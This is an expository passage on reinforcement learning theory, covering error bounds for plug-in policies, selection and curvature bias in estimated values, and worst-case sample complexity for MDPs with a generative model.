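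Arbitrary errors in value can produce the extra factor, as the example with left and right shows. There, the approximate values make going left look better at every step, and the agent loses 0.19 each time. The approximate values don't account for this repeated loss. The left state's approximate value is 50.1, although an agent that always goes left earns only 31.

No estimated model could produce those numbers. The value of a policy in a model must equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing with it. Always going left earns a reward of 0.31 per step regardless of the transitions, so it has a value of 31 in any model with these rewards. Always going right likewise has a value of 50. The plug-in policy would therefore go right even if the estimated transition probabilities were completely wrong.

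In any estimated model, V̂^π̂ is the total that the plug-in policy would earn over the whole future if the model were true. The agent compares it with V̂^π⋆, the same total for the optimal policy, and the error in each already includes the factor of H for repetition. Singh and Yee start with an error in the total value, treat it as a possible mistake at a single step, and multiply by H again to allow for repetition. This second factor is necessary when the source of the approximate values is unknown, but it counts the repetition twice when they come from one model.

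Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020) use the same split in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*. They consider the weaker guarantees that earlier researchers proved for the plug-in method "a matter of analysis", not a limitation of the method.

The older route has the advantage of requiring the estimated probabilities to average only one set of values correctly, the true optimal values V⋆, which do not depend on the sample. The split also involves the value of π̂, a policy chosen with the same data that produced the errors in P̂.

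### Errors that do little harm

The bounds above assume the worst case for both the visits and the values. According to the identity, a model error has little effect if the policy rarely visits the state where the error occurs, or if the values it misweights are nearly equal.

The true and estimated probabilities for a state-action pair both add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the one-step error. The error depends only on the differences between the values of the possible next states. If those values all lie within D of one another, the one-step error is at most γδD and the error in the policy's value is at most γδDH. When D doesn't grow with the horizon, this bound has only one factor of H, as it does for a reward error.

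The courier's problem is an example of this. The error of 0.2 in the breakdown probability was four times as large as the error in the three-state example, yet the estimated value of never servicing the van was only 0.98 too high. A broken van is just a week behind a working one, so their values in the estimated model differ by less than 0.8. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long but hardly changes that difference, so the value error grows only about tenfold, to 10.2. In the three-state example, the same change would increase the error a hundredfold for a sufficiently small δ.

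Suppose a policy spends one step in 10,000 in some remote state. With H = 100, that is about 0.01 discounted visits. Even if the agent moves from there to a state worth 100 in the estimated model and to one worth 0 in the true process, the error in the policy's value is only about 1. This holds only if the agent starts elsewhere. The planning loss is the largest loss over all starting states, and an agent that starts in the remote state visits it at least once. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári call this way of measuring error "rather unforgiving" and derive bounds that weight states differently.

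An error about an action adds to the evaluation errors of π⋆ and π̂ only if one of these policies takes that action. If the error makes a bad action look even worse, for example, the plug-in policy π̂ still avoids it and the agent loses nothing. But if the error makes the bad action look best, π̂ takes it, and the error counts in full toward its evaluation error. Evaluating one fixed policy is simpler because its actions do not depend on the errors. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) proves a simulation lemma that requires the model to be accurate only for the policy being evaluated.

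Errors in the estimated probabilities of different next states can also cancel. Suppose an action leads to one of a million states with equal probability, and the values of those states are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A thousand samples miss at least 99.9% of the possible next states, so δ is about 0.999 and any bound based on δ is useless. But the estimated average value of the next state is the mean of a thousand random draws, so its typical error is only 0.9.

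This is why Kearns and Singh's "terrible approximation" could support a near-optimal plan. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári also argue that a model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere for its plans to be good. They note that the earliest bound of this kind on policy loss, which Whitt published in 1978, required accuracy only in a very narrow sense. In the bounds above, the model needs to be accurate only about the average of particular value functions over the next states.

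The typical error is 0.9 when the values are fixed before the agent draws the sample. The optimal values V⋆ meet this condition, but the values of the plug-in policy depend on the sample. The planner chooses the policy with the highest value in the estimated model, and a policy can rank high because sampling errors happen to raise its estimated value.

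## Why the chosen policy looks better than it is

The plug-in policy looks better than it is for two reasons. First, the agent picks the policy with the highest estimated value. Second, value is a curved function of the transition probabilities, so an estimate can be too high on average even if the agent has only one policy to evaluate.

### Value is a curved function of the probabilities

In the three-state example, the estimate q̂ is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples of twenty is the true value, 0.05. The estimated value of always taking the risk, 1/(1−γ+γq̂), is biased:

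| Falls in 20 samples | Probability | Estimated value, γ = 0.99 | Estimated value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 16.8 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 3 or more | 0.08 | 6.3 or less | 4.3 or less |
| Average estimate | | 44.4 | 7.5 |
| True value | | 16.8 | 6.9 |

When γ is 0.99, one fewer fall than expected raises the estimated value by 83.2, while one more lowers it by only 7.6. The estimated value is therefore too high on average, even though the errors in q̂ average out to zero. When γ is 0.9, the changes are 3.1 and 1.6, so this curvature bias is much smaller.

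The curve comes from using the same q̂ at every step. To stay in the start state for 100 steps, the agent has to avoid a fall 100 times, which has an estimated probability of (1−q̂)¹⁰⁰. The true probability is 0.6%, but the average estimate is 36%, because a sample without falls makes survival look certain. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that this bias disappears in a task of fixed length if the agent draws separate samples for each time step, because the estimated chance of surviving is then a product of independent estimates and its average is correct. If the agent pools its samples across time steps, the bias returns, but it is at most a constant divided by n.

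Curvature bias can also be downward. Suppose an agent is stuck in a state that earns nothing, with a 5% chance at each step of escaping to a state worth 100. With γ = 0.99, the stuck state is worth 83.2. Estimates from twenty samples average only 55.6, because a set with no escapes makes the state look worthless. This bias of −27.6 mirrors the upward bias for the risky action.

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, derived an approximate formula for the bias in any finite MDP. For a fixed policy π and known rewards that depend only on the state and action, it is

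average of V̂^π − V^π ≈ γ²XQV^π.

Here X is the matrix of discounted visits, (I − γP_π)⁻¹. The matrix Q combines the sampling errors at each state with the chance of returning to it. Its entry for states i and j is Σ_k Cov(P̂_ij, P̂_ik) X_ki, where P̂_ij is the estimated probability of moving from i to j and X_ki is the discounted visits to i from k. If the agent could never return to a state, the errors there would cause no bias. When the agent must also estimate rewards that vary with the next state, the formula has a second term for the correlation between reward errors and transition errors. Reward errors alone cause no bias, because value is linear in the rewards.

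For the risky action, the formula reduces to γ²V³q(1−q)/n. With twenty samples, it gives 0.63 for γ = 0.9, close to the exact bias of 0.59. For γ = 0.99, it gives 11.1, far below the exact 27.6, because it drops all terms beyond second order, which matter when the errors are large.

Mannor and colleagues also approximate the standard deviation of the estimate, which for the risky action is γV²√(q(1−q)/n). The bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard deviation as 1/√n, so with enough data the bias is the smaller problem. At the break-even point, where q is about 1/H and V is H/2, the bias under these approximations is about ½√(H/n) standard deviations, so curvature bias is a serious concern mainly when n is not much larger than H.

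Mannor and colleagues tested these formulas on records from a mail-order company that decided every two or three weeks which customers to send a catalogue. The data cover 1.72 million customers and 164 million customer-periods. The researchers sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought something, how many items they had bought and the average price. They treated the model estimated from all the data as the truth, then estimated the value of the company's existing mailing policy from small parts of the data.

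Across 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations, with γ = 0.98, the estimates averaged $28.65 per customer, against a true value of $28.54. This bias of $0.11 was negligible compared with the standard deviation of $0.97. In subsamples of 1.6 million observations, the average size of the bias rose from 0.12% of the value for γ = 0.5 to 2.38% for γ = 0.996, though the standard deviation was still larger, at 5.26%. Confidence intervals of two standard deviations, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time, contained it 95.5% of the time for γ = 0.98 but only 92.2% for γ = 0.996.

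### Choosing the highest of several estimates

Suppose the start state of the three-state example offers ten risky actions as well as the safe one. All ten have the same 5% chance of a fall, and the agent samples each twenty times. The chance of seeing no falls from a particular risky action is still 36%, but the chance of seeing none from at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.64¹⁰, or about 99%. When that happens, the plug-in policy takes an action with no observed falls at every step. With γ at 0.99, the average planning loss rises from 11.9 to 32.8, although the agent has ten times as much data as before.

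Each estimate is as accurate as it was with one risky action. The agent does worse because it picks the action with the highest estimate, and with more actions to choose from, it is more likely that one of the estimates is far too high.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. They define disappointment as the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their basic example, in which every option has the same true value and the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of an estimate with three options and 1.54 with ten.

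If the individual estimates are unbiased, the average disappointment (the chosen option's estimate minus its true value) cannot be negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The difference between estimate and true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one, where it averages zero.

The chosen policy can look better than it is even when its value is linear in the estimated parameters. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a single state with two actions whose rewards both average zero. The value is linear in the estimated rewards, so neither action's estimate is biased. But the planner picks the action with the larger estimate, and the larger of the two is above zero on average.

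In the example with ten risky actions, curvature raises the average estimate for a fixed risky action by 27.6, to 44.4. Selecting the highest of the ten estimates raises the average by another 54.6, to 99.0. With 2,000 samples per action instead of twenty, the curvature bias falls to about 0.1 and the standard deviation of each estimate is about 1.4. Selection then adds about 1.54 standard deviations, or 2.1. More data reduces both biases, but selection bias falls more slowly because it is proportional to the standard deviation.

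The catalogue data show a similar difference. With γ at 0.98 and about 1.6 million observations, the bias in the estimated value of the company's existing policy averaged about 12 cents. When Mannor and colleagues used the same amount of data to compute a plug-in policy, its estimated value was too high by about $2.12, or 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. That error is about two fifths of the $5.05 improvement of the best policy over the company's own.

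Judging the problem by the number of policies can exaggerate it, because the policies' estimated values are usually correlated. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be estimated too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate, which is the one chosen, is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always have the same error, the chosen one is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. Two policies that differ only in a rarely visited state share most of their errors, so choosing between them adds little selection bias.

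### Disappointment and planning loss

For an MDP, the disappointment is V̂^π̂ − V^π̂, the estimated value of the plug-in policy minus its true value. It can be large even when the planning loss, V⋆ − V^π̂, is small.

Without the safe action, the agent can only choose among the ten identical risky ones. Every policy is then optimal, with a value of 16.8, and the planning loss is zero for any sample. But the plug-in policy almost always has an estimated value of 100, and the average disappointment is 82.2.

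A policy can also have a planning loss without any disappointment. In the original example with γ at 0.9, three or more falls lead the agent to choose the safe action by mistake. The agent knows the value of the safe action exactly, so it gets what it expected. The disappointment is zero but the planning loss is 1.9, and the agent's own rewards would give it no sign of the mistake.

There is a connection on average, however. For any starting state,

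disappointment − loss = V̂^π̂ − V⋆ ≥ V̂^π⋆ − V^π⋆,

because π̂ has the highest value in the estimated model. The right-hand side is the error in the estimated value of the optimal policy. If this error averages zero, the average loss is no larger than the average disappointment.

Smith and Winkler's example with three options shows how differently the two can behave. The true values are a fixed gap apart, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The table uses the disappointment figures from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced those in the original paper because of a simulation error. The table's last column multiplies the gap by the probability of a wrong choice, which gives a minimum for the average loss.

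| Gap between options | Average disappointment | Probability of the best choice | Average loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, so the choice does not matter. The loss from mistakes peaks when the gap between the options is intermediate, because mistakes are then fairly common and fairly serious. With the correction, disappointment falls more slowly as the gap widens than the original paper suggested. At a gap of 1, for example, it is 0.54 instead of the published 0.22.

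Selection bias is easy to remove from the estimate. Mannor and colleagues split the data in two, using one part to choose the policy and the other to evaluate it. The errors that made the policy look good in the first part are independent of the errors in the second. With ten identical risky actions, twenty fresh samples of the chosen action would lower its average estimated value from 99.0 to 44.4. The remaining excess of 27.6 is curvature bias, which fresh data do not remove.

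Splitting the data doesn't improve the policy, and it leaves less data for choosing one. When Mannor and colleagues used a fifth of the catalogue data for planning, with γ at 0.98, the disappointment averaged 1.59% of the optimal value and the planning loss 0.87%. Neither percentage rose steadily with γ, and both were lowest at 0.996. But they had plenty of data, with over 100,000 observations per state on average, and the effective horizon was at most 250. They offer no remedy for the planning loss, which they consider partly unavoidable when the true model is unknown.

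Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision-maker starts with a prior distribution for the true values, combines it with the estimates, and chooses the option with the highest average value under the resulting distribution. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. It can also change which option they choose, because it pulls unreliable estimates further towards the prior. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker may have no good source for the prior.

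### A guarantee that has to cover the chosen policy

Selection also complicates proofs about the plug-in policy. For a policy fixed in advance, the estimated average of the true values V^π over the next states is a sample mean of n independent draws between 0 and H. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of t or more to 2e^(−2nt²/H²).

This argument fails for the plug-in policy because its values depend on the sample. Agarwal and colleagues identify this dependence as the main challenge in analysing the method. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability for each policy separately can fail on a different 5% of samples for each policy. The planner searches all the policies, so it may select one for which its sample is misleading.

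One solution is to require accuracy for every policy at once. There are A^S deterministic policies, since the agent picks one of A actions in each of S states. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of failure. To keep the total below ζ, it is enough to make each policy's probability of failure less than ζ/A^S. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every state-action pair then gives

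n ≥ (H²/2t²)·[ln(2SA/ζ) + S ln A].

For a single fixed policy, the term S ln A would be absent. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ζ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 12.9 and S ln A is about 2,303, so covering every policy takes about 180 times as many samples. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, but the number of extra samples is proportional to the logarithm of that number.

The one-step errors are then of order H√(S/n), and they add up over the horizon to an error of order H²√(S/n). RL Theory concludes that a planning loss of at most ε requires about S²AH⁴/ε² samples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Evaluating a fixed policy requires about SAH⁴/ε². Since the model has about S²A transition probabilities, this kind of guarantee requires enough data to estimate the whole model fairly well, but Kearns and Singh had shown that so much data is unnecessary.

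Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also count policies, and point out that the logarithm of the count is added to the logarithm of 1/ζ instead of multiplying it. If ζ is small enough, covering all policies adds almost nothing to the total. But in the example with 1,000 states, ζ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the two terms to be equal.

The extra factor S reflects a real difficulty in evaluating every policy. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 states with equal probability. In each state, the agent can choose a good action that earns 1 per step forever or a bad one that earns nothing. After 10,000 samples, some states have appeared more often than expected and others less often. With γ at 0.99, the estimated model overestimates the value of a policy that chooses the good action only in the states that appeared more often than expected by about 12. The typical error for a policy that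 chooses the good action in a fixed half of the states is only 0.5.

The planner would never choose that policy, because the good action is better in every state. The plug-in policy takes the good action everywhere, so all 1,000 states are worth 100. Because the values are equal, the errors in the states' probabilities have no effect.

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove this difference in general for tasks of fixed length. Any method that estimates a model needs an extra factor of S in samples to evaluate all policies accurately, but plug-in estimates don't need it for policies close to the best one in the estimated model. The plug-in policy is always in that group, so the factor S in the simple guarantee comes from covering policies that the planner would not choose. Agarwal and colleagues remove it with a proof technique that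 separates the samples at each state from the values they are used to average.

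## How many samples are needed in the worst case

Suppose an agent draws n next states from every state-action pair using a generative model, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as an idealized sampling mechanism. Theorists now know, up to a constant factor, how large n must be for the plug-in policy to lose at most ε with probability at least 1−ζ, whatever the true transition probabilities are. The number of samples must grow as H³/ε² times a logarithm, and no method that fixes its sample sizes in advance can succeed with slower growth.

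### A loop that is hard for any method

The difficulty appears even in a process with no decisions. In state 1 the agent earns 1, then stays in state 1 with probability p. Otherwise it moves to state 2, where it earns nothing forever. This is the risky action of the three-state example with p in place of 1−q, so the value of state 1 is V = 1/(1−γp).

An agent that knows everything except p can estimate it by p̂, the fraction of its n samples that stayed in state 1. The typical error in p̂ is √(p(1−p)/n). Differentiating V with respect to p gives a slope of γ/(1−γp)², so the typical error in the estimated value is about

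γ/(1−γp)² · √(p(1−p)/n).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives

n ≈ γ²p(1−p) / [(1−γp)⁴ε²].

RL Theory chooses p = γ. Then 1−p equals 1/H and 1−γp is close to 2/H, so n is about H³/(16ε²). The squared slope contributes a factor of H⁴. Because p is close to one, the agent rarely leaves and the estimate of p varies little from sample to sample, which reduces H⁴ to H³.

With γ and p both at 0.99, the value of state 1 is 50.25 and its slope with respect to p is about 2,500. With 1,000 samples, the typical error in p̂ is 0.0031, which causes an error of about 8 in the value. Reducing that error to 1 takes about 62,000 samples of a single state-action pair.

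Other values of p are easier or slightly harder. The table keeps γ at 0.99 and changes the chance of leaving.

| Chance of leaving (1−p) | Value of state 1 | Slope | Samples for a typical error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 83 | 625 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 2,500 | 62,000 |
| 0.0033 | 75.2 | 5,600 | 104,000 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 8,200 | 67,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | 9,700 | 9,400 |

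If the agent leaves quickly, the value is small and hardly depends on p. If it almost never leaves, the value depends strongly on p, but nearly every sample is the same, so p̂ is very accurate. The hardest case is in between, when the chance of leaving is about 1/(3H).

The cubic growth applies when ε stays fixed as the horizon lengthens. With ε = 1, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the requirement from 62,000 samples to 62 million. But an error of 1 is 1% of the highest possible value, H, at γ = 0.99 and only 0.1% at γ = 0.999. If the error must instead be at most a fraction c of H, substituting ε = cH gives n ≈ H/(16c²), which grows only in proportion to H. An error of 1% of H then takes about 620,000 samples at γ = 0.999. The requirement also grew linearly in the three-state example, where the risk of a very bad policy became small once n was several times H.

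### From one loop to many state-action pairs

The loop shows that a value can be hard to estimate, but an agent can often choose well without accurate values. To make estimation errors lead to a bad choice, RL Theory gives state 1 several actions, each with its own probability of staying there, and makes one slightly better than the rest.

Suppose there are ten actions. Nine of them keep the agent in state 1 with probability 0.99, and the tenth does so with probability 0.9908. Always taking the tenth action is worth about 52.25, which is 2 more than always taking any other. In 1,000 samples of each action, the agent leaves state 1 an average of 10 times with an ordinary action and 9.2 times with the best one. The standard deviation of each count is about 3, so the agent can learn almost nothing from the counts about which action is best.

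With 62,000 samples per action, the expected numbers are 620 and 572, each with a standard deviation of about 25. With only two actions, the plug-in policy would choose the worse one about 8% of the time. With ten actions, it still misses the best one about 35% of the time, because any of the other nine may look better by chance. Reducing this to 8% takes roughly 160,000 samples per action.

Copying the whole arrangement S times extends the argument to many states. The planning loss is the largest loss over all starting states, so one wrong choice anywhere is enough to miss the target. The agent has to learn about each of the SA pairs separately, so the total number of samples is at least of order SAH³/ε². With more pairs, sampling error is also more likely to cause a wrong choice somewhere, which adds a factor of log(SA/ζ).

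The argument applies however the agent uses its data. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues give a version for tasks of fixed length. They start with a base process and construct a set of alternatives, each differing from it at a single state-action pair. If an algorithm takes few samples of the pair changed in one alternative, its data are almost as likely under that alternative as under the base process. An algorithm that usually gives the right answer for the base process will then usually give the same answer for the alternative, where that answer is wrong.

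Azar and colleagues proposed this lower bound in 2012 for estimating the optimal action values. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues point out that the proof covers only algorithms that make independent predictions for independent state-action pairs. Zurek and Chen report gaps in the version that Azar and colleagues published in 2013. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen prove a replacement bound that applies directly to choosing a policy and includes the factor log(SA/ζ).

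Their proof assumes that the agent fixes the number of samples for each pair in advance. An adaptive agent can use earlier results to choose what to sample next, for example by no longer sampling actions that look bad. The lower bound that Zurek and Chen list for adaptive agents has the same H³ but only log(1/ζ). With 1,000 states, ten actions and ζ = 0.05, the two logarithms differ by a factor of about four. Under the known bounds, adaptive sampling could therefore reduce the worst-case number of samples by about this factor, but by no more than a constant multiple of it.

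### From H⁶ to H⁴

An upper bound is a number of samples sufficient for the plug-in policy to reach accuracy ε. Early proofs gave upper bounds far above the lower bound, mostly because they multiplied errors by H too many times.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the one-step error for a fixed set of values by about H/√n, ignoring logarithms. The older argument for bounding planning loss in terms of model error multiplies this by H twice, which gives a loss bound of order H³/√n. Making this bound at most ε requires n of order H⁶/ε².

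Comparing the optimal and plug-in policies within one model avoids the second multiplication and lowers the number of samples needed to H⁴/ε². The number is S times larger if the proof covers every policy at once.

In 2013, Azar and colleagues showed how to estimate the optimal action values to within ε using about H³/ε² samples per state-action pair, which is the best possible rate. But if nothing is known about how action values were estimated, converting them into a policy may multiply the error by H, and offsetting that takes H² times as many samples. According to the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, the resulting guarantee for a policy therefore required on the order of H⁵/ε² samples per pair when ε is at most 1.

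For a horizon of H = 100 and ε = 1, the H⁶, H⁵ and H⁴ rates correspond to 10¹², 10¹⁰ and 10⁸ samples per pair, and the simplest proof of the H⁴ rate multiplies the last figure by S. The lower bound grows as H³, or 10⁶ before its constant. Two separate improvements close this gap, one by accounting for how much the values vary, which removes a factor of H, and the other by removing S.

### Using the variance instead of the range

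Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of the quantity that the agent averages. For n independent draws between 0 and b, it limits the error of the sample mean, with probability 1−ζ, to

b√(ln(2/ζ)/(2n)).

Bernstein's inequality also uses the standard deviation σ of a single draw. Its limit is

σ√(2 ln(2/ζ)/n) + (2/3)·b ln(2/ζ)/n.

The loop shows how much this can help. With γ = p = 0.99, the next state is worth 50.25 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01, so σ is only 5.0, while b can be as large as 100. With 10,000 samples and ζ = 0.05, Hoeffding's limit on the one-step error is 1.36 and Bernstein's is 0.16. The agent makes about 50 discounted visits to state 1, so the limits on the error in that state's value are about 68 and 8. Hoeffding's limit is useless here because it is larger than the value itself, which is about 50.

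For other actions Bernstein's inequality gives no such advantage. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 100 or to one worth 0, σ is 50, and the limit is as large as Hoeffding's. The argument still works because a policy cannot face that much uncertainty at every step. Once the agent reaches the state worth 100, it is certain to earn 1 per step from then on, so σ is 0.

Azar and colleagues made this precise with a fact about the total discounted reward that an agent actually receives. For a fixed policy, let Σ(s) be the variance of that total when the agent starts in s, and let σ²(s) be the variance of the value of the next state. Then

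Σ(s) = γ²[σ²(s) + average of Σ over the next state].

Applying this equation repeatedly shows that Σ(s) is the sum of the expected one-step variances along the agent's path, weighted by γ², γ⁴, γ⁶ and so on. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², however long the process runs.

The value-difference identity uses discounted visits, which have weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. Agarwal and colleagues show that changing the weights costs at most a factor of 2, so the one-step variances summed over discounted visits come to at most 2H². Since there are H discounted visits in all, the average variance per visit is at most 2H, and the average standard deviation is at most √(2H). The standard deviations therefore add up to at most

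H·√(2H) = √2·H^(3/2).

For a horizon H of 100, the total-variance lemma limits the sum of the standard deviations over all steps to about 1,400. Assuming that every step could have a standard deviation of H would give a limit of H², or 10,000. A loop visited 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5 at each visit, has a sum of 250, and a single even-odds gamble between 100 and 0 contributes 50.

Combining the lemma with Bernstein's inequality, RL Theory limits the main part of the error in a fixed policy's value to

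2√(H³L/n) + (2/3)·H²L/n,

where L = ln(2SA/ζ). The second term is smaller than the first once n exceeds about HL/9. From then on the error shrinks as √(H³/n), and n of order H³/ε² is enough.

The lemma applies only when the values and the visits come from the same process, but each form of the value-difference identity takes one from the true MDP and the other from the estimated model. Agarwal and colleagues replace the estimated values with the true ones and add a term for the difference between them. This difference is the error they are trying to bound, so it appears on both sides of the inequality, multiplied on the right by a factor of order H/√n. If that factor is below one, which requires n to be larger than about H², they can move the term to the left and solve for the error.

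Li and colleagues identify this step as the reason the proof fails with fewer samples. At n = H², the bound √(H³/n) equals √H, so the result covers only target losses of √H or less. For H = 100, that limit is 10. Even if a loss of 30 is acceptable, the proof still requires about 10,000 samples per pair, ignoring logarithms, whereas H³/ε² would be about 1,100.

### Separating the policy from its data

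Bernstein's inequality also assumes that the values are fixed before the agent draws the sample. But the plug-in policy's estimated values V̂⋆ depend on all the samples, including those at the state-action pair where the proof needs to bound the error.

Fixed-length tasks are easier to analyse if the agent samples each time step separately. The planner works backwards from the end, so the values for the next step depend only on samples from later steps, and Li and colleagues need no special technique to analyse the plug-in policy. In a discounted process, the same samples of a state-action pair are used every time the agent returns to it, so the values of later states depend on those samples too.

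Agarwal and colleagues break this dependence with an absorbing-state construction. They alter the estimated model so that the agent never leaves a chosen state s and receives a reward of (1−γ)u there at every step. The value of s is then u, and the optimal values of the altered model do not depend on any sample taken in s. If u equals V̂⋆(s), every other state also has the same optimal value as in the original estimated model, because the Bellman equations for those states and the value of s are unchanged.

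In the courier's estimated model, a working van was worth 7.87. Suppose the courier replaces the working van with an income of 0.787 per week forever, which is also worth 7.87. A broken van that will turn into this income next week is still worth 0.9 × 7.87, or 7.09. The courier needed only the number 7.87 to calculate this, not the breakdown records.

The value of u still comes from the records, but it is a single number rather than a choice among Aˢ policies. Agarwal and colleagues therefore choose a grid of candidate values for u without using the samples in s. For each candidate, the altered model's values are independent of those samples, so Bernstein's inequality applies. A union bound then extends the bound to the whole grid.

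The grid does not have to contain V̂⋆(s) exactly, because changing u changes the value of every state by at most the same amount. If the courier had used 8 instead of 7.87, the broken van would be worth 7.20 instead of 7.09. Hoeffding's inequality confines V̂⋆(s) to an interval around V⋆(s), and H² evenly spaced points in this interval are close enough together.

For H = 100 the grid has 10,000 points, which adds 9.2 to the logarithm, compared with the 2,303 added by covering every policy in an MDP with 1,000 states and ten actions. Covering the grid instead of every policy removes the factor S from the number of samples per pair.

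The construction works because the plug-in policy is optimal in the estimated model, so its values there satisfy the Bellman equation for optimal values. It gives no guarantee for an arbitrary policy chosen using the data, but it does allow for a nearly optimal one. In Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, a policy that falls short of the best one in the estimated model by x adds at most 9Hx to the bound on the loss.

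### The range of each guarantee

Later work showed that the H³ rate also holds for larger target losses and smaller samples. The table omits constant factors. Its last column gives the largest target loss covered when H is 100 and there are 1,000 states.

| Result | Samples per pair | Target losses covered | Largest ε in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 | H³ log(SA/ζ)/ε² | ε ≤ √(H/S) | 0.32 |
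| Agarwal and colleagues, 2020 | H³ log(SAH/ζ)/ε² | ε ≤ √H | 10 |
| Li and colleagues, 2020, with perturbed rewards | H³ log(SAH/(εζ))/ε² | ε ≤ H | 100 |
| Zurek and Chen, *The Plug-in Approach* | H³ log³(SAH/(εζ))/ε² | ε ≤ H | 100 |
| Zurek and Chen, *Bellman Residual Bracketing* | H³ log(SA/ζ)/ε² | ε ≤ H | 100 |

The 2013 result by Azar and colleagues applies only when n is at least about SH², which is more samples than the model has transition probabilities. The result by Agarwal and colleagues also covers sample sizes too small to estimate the model accurately, provided there are enough states.

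Li and colleagues covered every meaningful target loss, but for a slightly altered method in which the agent adds an independent random amount between 0 and a small number ξ to each reward before planning. Their proof has to separate both the plug-in policy and its values from the data. When two policies are almost tied, a tiny change in the model could change which one the planner chooses. The random amounts added to the rewards make such near-ties unlikely.

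Li and colleagues set ξ in proportion to ε/(H·S⁵A⁵). With 1,000 states, ten actions, H = 100 and ε = 1, ξ is on the order of 10⁻²², so small that an ordinary computer would lose it to rounding when adding it to a reward near 1. But they note that a power of one works as well as a power of five, which makes ξ about 10⁻⁶. Their alternative method randomizes the choice of action instead of the rewards. The agent draws a small random threshold and, in each state, takes the lowest-numbered action whose estimated value is within that threshold of the best.

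Zurek and Chen resolved an open question in *The Plug-in Approach* by showing that the plug-in policy does not need altered rewards. They handle the mismatch between true and estimated quantities by repeating the argument. The leftover term has the same form as the original error, but with the values squared. Bounding that term leaves another with fourth powers, then eighth powers, and so on. Each new term appears under one more square root and so matters less. About log₂(log₂ H) rounds are enough, or roughly three for a horizon of 100. These steps require only bounds on simple functions of the two MDPs, so the absorbing-state construction is sufficient without changing the rewards. The resulting sample bound includes a cubed logarithm.

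*Bellman Residual Bracketing*, from November 2026, reduces the cubed logarithm to log(SA/ζ), which matches the lower bound. Zurek and Chen keep the idea of giving one state an artificial value u but dispense with the grid. They examine how far u is from satisfying the Bellman equation for one action in that state, under the true probabilities:

φ(u) = (u − r)/γ − average value of the next state when s is worth u.

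φ(u) increases with u because raising u by 1 raises the first term by 1/γ, which is more than 1, and raises the average next value by at most 1. If the action is the one the planner uses in s, the size of φ(u) at u = V̂⋆(s) is exactly the one-step error that the proof needs to bound. The proof therefore needs only two values of u, chosen without using the samples for that action, with one almost certainly below V̂⋆(s) and the other almost certainly above it. φ(V̂⋆(s)) then lies between the values of φ at these two points. Using two points instead of H² removes H from the logarithm.

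The theorem holds for every policy whose value in the estimated model is within H/n of the best. With H = 100 and n = 10,000, the planner can stop when its policy's value is within 0.01 of the best value in that model.

All these totals grow with the number of state-action pairs, but an agent that knows how the pairs are related can sample fewer of them. If the transition probabilities are linear in K known features of each pair, and every pair's features are a weighted average of those of K anchor pairs, the agent needs to sample only the anchors. The same weighted average of the anchors' estimated transition probabilities gives an estimate for any other pair. Because the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, these estimates are also valid probability distributions.

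### Averaging over whole futures

In 2025, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues reached the H³ rate using the trajectory tree method, an older planning technique in which an agent draws one random outcome for each possible choice and then evaluates every policy against those same outcomes. Their approach uses neither the variance nor the absorbing-state construction.

Their basic object is a "world", which assigns one sampled next state to every state, action and time step. A world is deterministic, so a policy's value in it is easy to compute. With two states, two actions, three steps and three samples for each combination, there are 3¹², or 531,441, different worlds. The central observation is that a policy's value in the estimated model is its average value over all worlds. The plug-in policy therefore has the highest average value across the worlds.

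Most of these worlds share samples, so their values are dependent. But Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues can group them into batches whose worlds share no samples, and a lesser-known version of Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages over such batches. In a discounted process, they cut each world off after about H ln(4H/ε) steps, since later rewards add little to the total. Each world then uses that many samples per pair, so n samples per pair yield about n/H independent worlds, up to the logarithm. Each world's total reward lies between 0 and H, so the error of their average is of order H/√(n/H), which is √(H³/n) again.

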